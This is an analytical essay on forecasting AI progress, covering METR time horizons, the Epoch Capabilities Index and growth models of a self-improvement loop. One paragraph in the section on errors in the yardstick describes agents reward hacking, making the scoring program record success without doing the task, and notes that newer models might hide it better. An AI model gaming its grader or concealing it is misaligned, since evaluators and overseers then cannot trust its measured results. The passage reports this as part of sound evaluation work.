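p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here b measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate.

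METR first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers imply that b is about 0.58, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The last two rows of the table extend the curve to success rates that METR does not report.

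| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require a great many very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. The table still shows how much the time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar when unreliability is the main weakness of current AI. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of success rate affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

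### The trend and its doubling time

METR fits a trend line to the horizons of the models that led the field, as Epoch AI does for training compute, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. The first five horizons below come from the larger set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The last is a later estimate that Lee (2026) discusses in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

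| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

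The doubling time depends on where the line starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

An estimate with a later starting year describes the current pace better but relies on fewer models. The new task set had only 11 record-setting models, and even the estimate since 2023 has an interval from 107 to 161 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during the first part of 2025. One or two new models could also change the most recent rate, 89 days, by a lot.

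In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. The penalty had been too strong, which made the curves too flat, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published that month. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a forecast by only one to two months.

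A bigger problem is that METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. It needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of the model's ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, which is why the interval around its estimate extends to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote of this estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

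METR replaced the exhausted test set in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

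### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses existing benchmarks instead of timed tasks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues. They gave each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

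A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores at once. No model has to take every test, as long as enough models have taken more than one. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 2.9 |
| C | 99% | 70% | 5.2 |

The easy test barely distinguishes B from C, and the hard test is useless for A. But the easy test places B 2.9 units above A, and the hard test places C another 2.2 units above B, so A and C can be compared on the same scale. Saturation therefore doesn't prevent comparison, provided that researchers keep adding harder tests before the best models have mastered all the old ones.

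The units are arbitrary. Adding ten to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. So a growth rate in ECI points means little until somebody connects it to something else. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Among the models METR has tested, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, a rule of thumb that Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 14 points a year, the horizon would therefore double about every 130 days. That nearly matches METR's rate since 2023 but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's own horizons.

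The index also rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model. If a model becomes much better at programming and no better at anything else, its score still rises, by an amount that depends on how many programming tests Epoch AI includes.

### When the horizon might reach a month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so to reach a month of work the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/12, or about 14, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(14), or 3.8, doublings. At METR's three rates, that would take 11, 16 or 25 months, giving dates of January 2027, June 2027 and early 2028.

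These dates all assume that the 12 hours is right. Starting from either end of METR's confidence interval instead gives a much wider range:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Months at 89 days | Months at 131 days | Months at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| 12 hours | 11 | 16 | 25 |
| 66 hours | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The starting point matters as much to this forecast as the doubling time, which is what people usually argue about. At the middle rate, the noise in a single measurement moves the forecast date by sixteen months.

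OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, which allows a first check of these growth rates. In seven months, Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours should have grown to 25 hours at the slowest rate, 36 at the middle rate and 62 at the fastest. Astra's horizon of "about a work week" is closest to the middle figure. However, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and when it changed them in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% even though the model was the same.

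A one-month horizon would not mean that AI could do a month of anyone's job. METR's testers start each task knowing nothing about the project, as a new contractor would. Someone who already knows the code might do a newcomer's month of work in a few days. METR also chose tasks that come with complete instructions and don't involve other people, unlike most jobs.

### Errors in the yardstick

Human working time is an odd measure of how hard a task is for a machine. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called its use a flawed premise, although they praised the care that went into the tasks. One task, writing a program to match payments across time zones and currencies, takes people nearly 24 hours on average. Marcus and Davis see no reason why every 24-hour task should be equally hard for an AI.

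METR's own results partly support them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly determines which tasks it can do. But METR's method only requires that success become less likely as tasks get longer, and that has been true so far.

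The human completion times are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human testers were also a small and biased sample. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. If the times were wrong by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

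If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which he could not test. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

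The choice of tasks affects the slope more. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the measured horizons of old models dropped and those of new ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably covered a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new set better, but the revision kept most of the old tasks and still changed the estimate by about 20%, which is a good reason not to quote doubling times to the day.

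An agent sometimes cheats by making the scoring program record a success without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people review them before deciding the final score. These decisions can greatly change the measured horizon. With a success curve as flat as that of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of a given length has twice the horizon of one that succeeds 50% of the time. If reviewers reversed their verdict on one run in ten at every task length, the horizon would roughly double or halve. Errors in these decisions would distort the trend if newer models cheat more often than older ones or hide it better.

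### Tests and real work

A program can check the answer to every task in METR's original set. Developers use the same kind of task to train models by reinforcement learning, so the horizon might measure progress on the kind of task where it is easiest. Witkin adds that METR's tasks, unlike much real work, rarely penalize mistakes or require the agent to manage a limited resource.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, to test how far the trend extends. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, though the data were often poorer. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran automatic checks.

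In the November update, METR asked models to do work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon for programming is therefore weak evidence about the horizon for choosing a research direction, which may be the work that self-improvement most depends on.

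Naam compares the benchmark with records of what AI does inside companies. He finds that AI completes 80% of real tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

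His criticism of the level is convincing, but his criticism of the growth rate depends heavily on the 80%. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to those figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives roughly:

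| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's trend since 2019. The 80% horizon hardly changed. On these figures, agents are quickly learning to do long tasks some of the time and only slowly becoming dependable on short ones. The calculation is crude, since two points determine each curve and 16 minutes is far outside the range of the data. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a forecaster who needs AI to work without supervision should be much more cautious than METR's main chart suggests.

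### A new rate, a one-off step or a loop

The horizon has grown faster since 2024 than it did before, but the fitted line doesn't show why. Progress may have settled at a new, faster rate. Developers may have made a single large gain, after which growth will return to the old rate. Or AI may have begun to speed up its own development, in which case progress will keep accelerating.

A new rate, a step and a loop all look alike for a while. Suppose the horizon had been doubling every seven months and then grew eightfold in a year. In the table below, the horizon keeps doubling every four months under the new rate, the step ends after a year, and each doubling in the loop takes nine-tenths as long as the one before.

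| Years since the change | New rate | One-off step | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 26 | 170 |
| 3 | 512 | 86 | 62,000 |

Halfway through the first year, the horizon predicted by the loop differs from the others by 8%. This difference would be too small to detect, because METR's interval for a single recent model runs from about half the estimate to more than double. By the third year, the loop predicts a horizon more than 700 times longer than the step does.

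Reasoning models are the obvious real example. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024, having trained it with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The other major developers soon did the same. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe the results in 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% in under a year, and the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. Most of these gains came without larger training runs.

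Growth may have sped up because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which they had barely used before. If a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, it can multiply that thirtyfold and still have 70% of its budget for everything else. Once the share is 30%, another thirtyfold increase requires a budget at least nine times as large. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online essay on METR's January estimates, predicts for this reason that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

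In early 2025, Greenblatt thought this scaling-up might bring a sudden jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks METR then used. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump. That counts against a single big step, but it is consistent with a moderately faster rate, or with a step spread over a couple of years while companies built more training environments. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, though the essay's prediction covers another year.

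The effect of a feedback loop is harder to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning made models better at programming, which is a large part of AI research. Both explanations predict faster growth in the same years. METR found that an exponential curve fit the time horizons much better than a hyperbolic one, but the comparison used models released up to March 2025, before most of the faster growth.

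The choice of models and measures also affects the answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could suggest a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but he thinks adding unreleased models, scored on Anthropic's internal index, makes the pattern look more like a steeper trend. Marcus points out that Mythos was close to trend on the ECI, which covers more than programming. If so, part of its jump on METR's chart may be noise or a gain specific to software.

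As with chess ratings, the shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Suppose that an agent needs many new skills to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, but few to go from one-week tasks to two-week tasks. Steady growth in skill would then bend METR's line upwards, even without a new method or a self-improvement loop. This matters to a forecaster who treats the bend as evidence of self-improvement, but not to one who only wants to know when AI will complete month-long software tasks, because hours are a real quantity.

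More data points would eventually rule out a one-off jump, but collecting them would take years, and a feedback loop would be far advanced by then. Evidence about what caused the faster growth could distinguish the two sooner. If reinforcement learning caused it, growth should slow as reinforcement learning's share of compute stops rising. If AI's own research caused it, the doubling time should keep falling even when growth in compute, staff and data does not speed up.

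## Growth models that test the self-improvement loop

Whether AI's help with AI research leads to runaway growth depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on reinvesting intelligence in itself, and noted that hardly anyone had analyzed Good's argument formally. Economists already had an equation for how discoveries in any industry make later ones easier or harder. They have since added AI to it and derived a condition for runaway growth that can be checked against data, though most of the data are still poor.

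### The Jones equation

Economists state the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more fertiliser gives 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1% more wheat gives 0.5% more bread, 1% more fertiliser gives 0.15% more bread.

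In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research produces new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency and L as the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves. Its elasticity with respect to labour is λ, which is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Its elasticity with respect to the existing level of efficiency is 1 − β, where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

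When λ and β are both 1, the equation reduces to dA/dt = L. A fixed staff then adds the same amount to A every year. A might go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, for example, so its growth rate would fall from 100% to 50% to 33%. A company that wanted to triple A every year would have to triple its staff every year.

More generally, A grows at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of labour is then λ/β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. An analyst can therefore calculate the return from these two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

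### Three ways the loop can go

The next step is to let AI do some of the research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Suppose that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by q%, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by p%. The total elasticity of progress to A, with outside inputs fixed, is then:

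E = (1 − β) + λpq

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the second is the loop through AI. If E is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises. If E is 1, growth is exponential. If E is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, so the acceleration is self-sustaining.

As a hypothetical example, let β be 0.6, λ be 0.8 and q be 1. If a 1% increase in capability raises research effort by 0.5%, E is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and progress slows. If the same increase raises research effort by 1%, E is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

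The simplest version of the model is dA/dt = A<sup>E</sup>, where A starts at 1 and t is in years. This is the growth rule kN<sup>1+b</sup> again, with k equal to 1 and E equal to 1 + b. Its solution is A = (1 + (1 − E)t)<sup>1/(1−E)</sup>, or e<sup>t</sup> when E is 1.

| Years | E = 0.6 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 20 | 98 |
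| 4 | 11 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 16 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the accelerating case is only about a third ahead of the one that fizzles out. Published estimates of one year's algorithmic progress differ by far more than that, so nobody could tell from the first year of data which case applies. After four years the gap is nearly 300-fold, but knowing which case applies is of little use to a forecaster by then.

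The infinite value in year five comes partly from the assumption that every improvement helps with research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a definite date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If E is still 1.2 but researchers can switch to better AI only once a year, A reaches 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and 76 after successive years. Annual growth rises from 100% in the first year to 192% in the fifth, which is still faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date. This is a more realistic picture of an accelerating loop than the right-hand column, because training and testing a model take months.

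### What earlier research shows about β

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated how much research it took to make successive improvements in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the elasticity of new progress to past progress is below 1 in these traditional industries, so steady growth has needed ever more research.

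The same evidence of falling research productivity can support a high return to research, which would make an intelligence explosion more plausible. For example, if the number of transistors on a semiconductor chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the eighteenfold fall in research productivity means that research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 7% a year, while transistor counts rose 41% a year. The return is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates, 0.35/0.067, or about 5. With λ equal to 1, β is only about 0.2. With a fixed staff, progress would still have slowed, but modest feedback from chips to chip research could have reversed that. Chips did help engineers design chips, but apparently not enough to have that effect.

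Closer evidence comes from software. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys ways of estimating these returns. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and published by Forethought, studies them for AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies find that past software progress was not self-sustaining without some additional feedback. Eth and Davidson conclude that AI could supply that feedback and that, if AI automates AI research, the loop could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up progress.

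These two findings are compatible. If AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips, then p times q is 1, and E exceeds 1 whenever the return to research, λ/β, exceeds 1. Under full automation, the debate about a software explosion is therefore about this ratio. When people did the research, the ratio could be well above 1 without an explosion, because better algorithms did not produce more researchers.

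### When research needs experiments too

Full automation of thinking would not automate everything, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. The effect of a million extra researchers depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. A standard formula lets an economist vary this, with L as research labour, X as experimental compute and both starting at 1:

R = ((L<sup>ρ</sup> + X<sup>ρ</sup>)/2)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

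A higher ρ means labour can replace experiments more easily. The table shows how total research effort, R, changes when labour increases and experimental compute does not.

| Increase in labour | Easy to substitute (ρ = 0.5) | In between (ρ near 0) | Hard to substitute (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

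In the last column, adding researchers can never more than double research effort. The loop also weakens as it runs, because 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort at the start but only 0.09% after labour has grown tenfold. A loop like this could start with E above 1 and fall below 1 within a few rounds.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out how easily AI companies can substitute labour and compute for each other, using changes in their relative price. If companies readily switch to whichever has become cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers must test them at near full scale, and a fixed number of chips allows fewer useful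 tests each year as models grow.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both, which would be cheap. If doubling either one alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, experiments are a serious bottleneck. Ideally, a company would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though the company could vary AI labour more cheaply than human labour.

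A loop can also stall when AI improves only some of the algorithms. If a process that uses half the training compute no longer needed any, total efficiency would only double. An algorithm may also be close to its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, which can improve by at most a factor of two if it is already 50% efficient. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, so they expect "growth spurts" that end once the easy improvements have been made.

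The skills that improve might also be too narrow to matter much outside AI research. AI that excels at optimising training code could keep E above 1 for algorithms while its value to a hospital or law firm grew at the old pace. In the model, the loop runs only through the skills that help with AI research, so other skills may not accelerate.

### Joining the loop to the trends

A forecast has to account for growth in compute, staff and revenue as well as progress in algorithms. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was an early attempt to combine them. Like Cotra's forecast, it works in effective compute, but in its model, progress in algorithms and hardware speeds up as AI becomes able to do more of the research. The starting point and early growth rates come from trend data, and the self-improvement loop later pushes growth above those rates.

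A hybrid model that combines the singularity argument with trend extrapolation is better than either approach alone, but it has the errors of both. It still needs a guess at how much effective compute it takes to automate research, because there is no trend to extrapolate for that quantity.

In April 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a more general theory, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* It replaces the single loop with a network in which several technologies and the economy contribute to one another's growth. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, the modeller makes a table of elasticities showing how much a 1% rise in each quantity speeds up progress in every other. The network accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the network's overall feedback, is above 1.

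An example with two technologies shows why the network matters. Suppose that software and chip design each have a total elasticity of 0.7 to their own level. Alone, each would slow down, because 0.7 is 0.3 short of 1. Suppose also that 1% better chips speed up software progress by 0.3%, and 1% better software speeds up chip progress by 0.4%. The pair accelerates if the product of the cross-effects (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12) exceeds the product of the shortfalls (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). It does in this case, and the dominant eigenvalue is about 1.05. If 1% better software sped up chip progress by only 0.2%, the product of the cross-effects would fall to 0.06 and the pair would slow down.

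Finding that one loop is too weak to cause acceleration on its own does not rule out acceleration in the whole system. Acceleration could also come through money, since more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips for training and experiments. The loops through factories and power stations are slower than the loop through software, but they may not be weaker.

### The 2026 calibration

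Cunningham and colleagues then put numbers on the basic software loop. The condition that E exceeds 1 can be rearranged by subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β:

(λ/β) × p × q > 1

The left side, called the loop gain here, has three parts: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of computing power also grew about threefold a year, so research effort did too, however the two are weighted. The return is therefore ln 3/ln 3, or 1. They leave out the computing power that companies use to run AI systems as researchers, which was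 probably a small part of research spending in the period the data cover.

They measure capability with the ECI. Across models, they find that capability has an elasticity of about 6.5 with respect to training compute, on a scale where one ECI point multiplies capability by e. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 15 ECI points. The scale is arbitrary, but its effect cancels out because a different scale would change p and q in opposite directions. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. As a rough check, compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold should together add about 16 points a year, which is close to the measured trend.

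There is almost no direct evidence about p, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how high it must be for the gain to exceed 1. With a return of 1 and q of 6.5, p must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

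They then estimate the actual productivity gain per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and more recently Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop gain of about 0.59 (0.56 with unrounded inputs), below the required 1. For the gain to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

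The gain of 0.59 is a different quantity from E in the worked example, despite being close to the 0.6 in its first column. The two are related by E = 1 − β(1 − gain), so they cross 1 together but otherwise differ unless β is 1:

| β | Loop gain | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The calibration doesn't determine β, so it can show which side of the threshold AI development is on, but not how quickly progress would die out or accelerate.

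### How much the inputs could move the answer

The fourfold gain is a weak estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. It also comes from users of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Opus 4.8. The threefold rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain too, since other estimates range from 2.5 to 10 times a year at the frontier. The next table shows the loop gain for different values of each, with everything else unchanged.

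| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one of the nine results, 1.18, is above 1. It combines the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, with a productivity figure that is probably too high. The tenfold estimate is also more recent, and research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year, the 1.18 would fall to 0.81.

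The estimate should also be lower because an increase in engineers' productivity does not raise the productivity of the whole research process by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues make this point but do not adjust for it. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its output multiplies total effort by 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6, and the estimated loop gain falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

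A second method in the paper doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. It treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. Evidence from 2023 on the tradeoff between bigger models and more computing per answer implies that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30% more copies. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives p. For p to reach 0.15, that share would have to be between half and all. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. If it is a tenth, the loop gain is between 0.1 and 0.2.

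The arguments for a higher estimate are just as serious. The estimate of 9 per cent is an average over more than a year of models, and the most recent ECI points have probably helped research more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, p would have been about 0.17 over those eight points, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think p is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

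The calibration also leaves out the loop through revenue, so 0.59 isn't a ceiling. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while the ECI has risen about 14 points a year. That is almost 8% more revenue per point. If better models caused all of that growth and companies increased training compute in proportion to revenue, this loop alone would have a gain of about 0.5. Added to 0.56, it would bring the total to just over 1. This estimate is generous, because investors rather than customers pay for much of the computing power, and revenue also grows as more people hear about existing products. The loop also can't continue indefinitely, because the size of the world economy limits spending on chips.

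A reasonable estimate of the loop gain for software alone in the period up to mid-2026 is therefore somewhat below 1, but the range of uncertainty extends well above 1.

### Why other estimates are lower

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If "stronger" refers to the same product of elasticities, his estimate implies a gain of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

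The gap between them is smaller than it looks. Reducing the fourfold productivity gain to labour's share of research gives 0.19, and the calculation from spending gives 0.1 to 0.2 if a tenth of the budget goes on AI researchers, so both results are in Naam's range. Much of the disagreement can come from whether an analyst treats engineers' reports of their own productivity as a measure of the company's total research effort.

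Naam also notes that OpenAI's systems can reliably complete only short research tasks without help, and that Anthropic reports no cases of AI completing research work entirely on its own. He concludes that fully autonomous self-improvement is not close.

This is good evidence about autonomy, but the loop doesn't require autonomy. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two and derives nearly the same threshold by a different route. His version of the loop gain is χa/σ, where a is the increase in research productivity that better AI could produce if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that increase that survives the company's development process, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. If a is 0.20, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.15, the loop gain is 0.67. If the company then learns to review and test AI's suggestions efficiently enough to raise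 χ to 0.8, the loop gain rises to 1.07 and crosses the threshold, with the same AI and with people still involved at every stage.

Burtsev's model also includes several companies. If two companies each have a gain of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, their combined gain is 1.1. An estimate from inside one company would leave out the gain from the other's improvements. This supports Hanson's view that innovation depends on a whole field exchanging improvements.

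Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* has a better reply to the idea that companies could make up for a weak loop by running enormous numbers of agents. Naam reports that more agents help a company solve many problems faster, but that their benefit on harder problems diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar result from a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human labour kept producing gains. If research needs new concepts more than a wider search, running more copies will do little to strengthen the loop.

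Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examined the cost of AI progress in *Are We Approaching an Intelligence Explosion?* (November 2026). Smith reports that they found progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress also required more research spending than before. They estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

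Their finding is mainly about β, so it is hard to compare directly with 0.59 or with Naam's 5 to 10. A positive β lowers the loop gain but does not by itself keep the gain below 1, and Cunningham and colleagues' return to research already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Spending is also an awkward measure of research effort, because the price of computing falls quickly while salaries don't, and there is no standard price index for AI research. If a company's spending doubles while its input prices fall by a fifth, its research effort is two and a half times what it was. Anyone who overlooked the price change would underestimate how much effort each improvement took.

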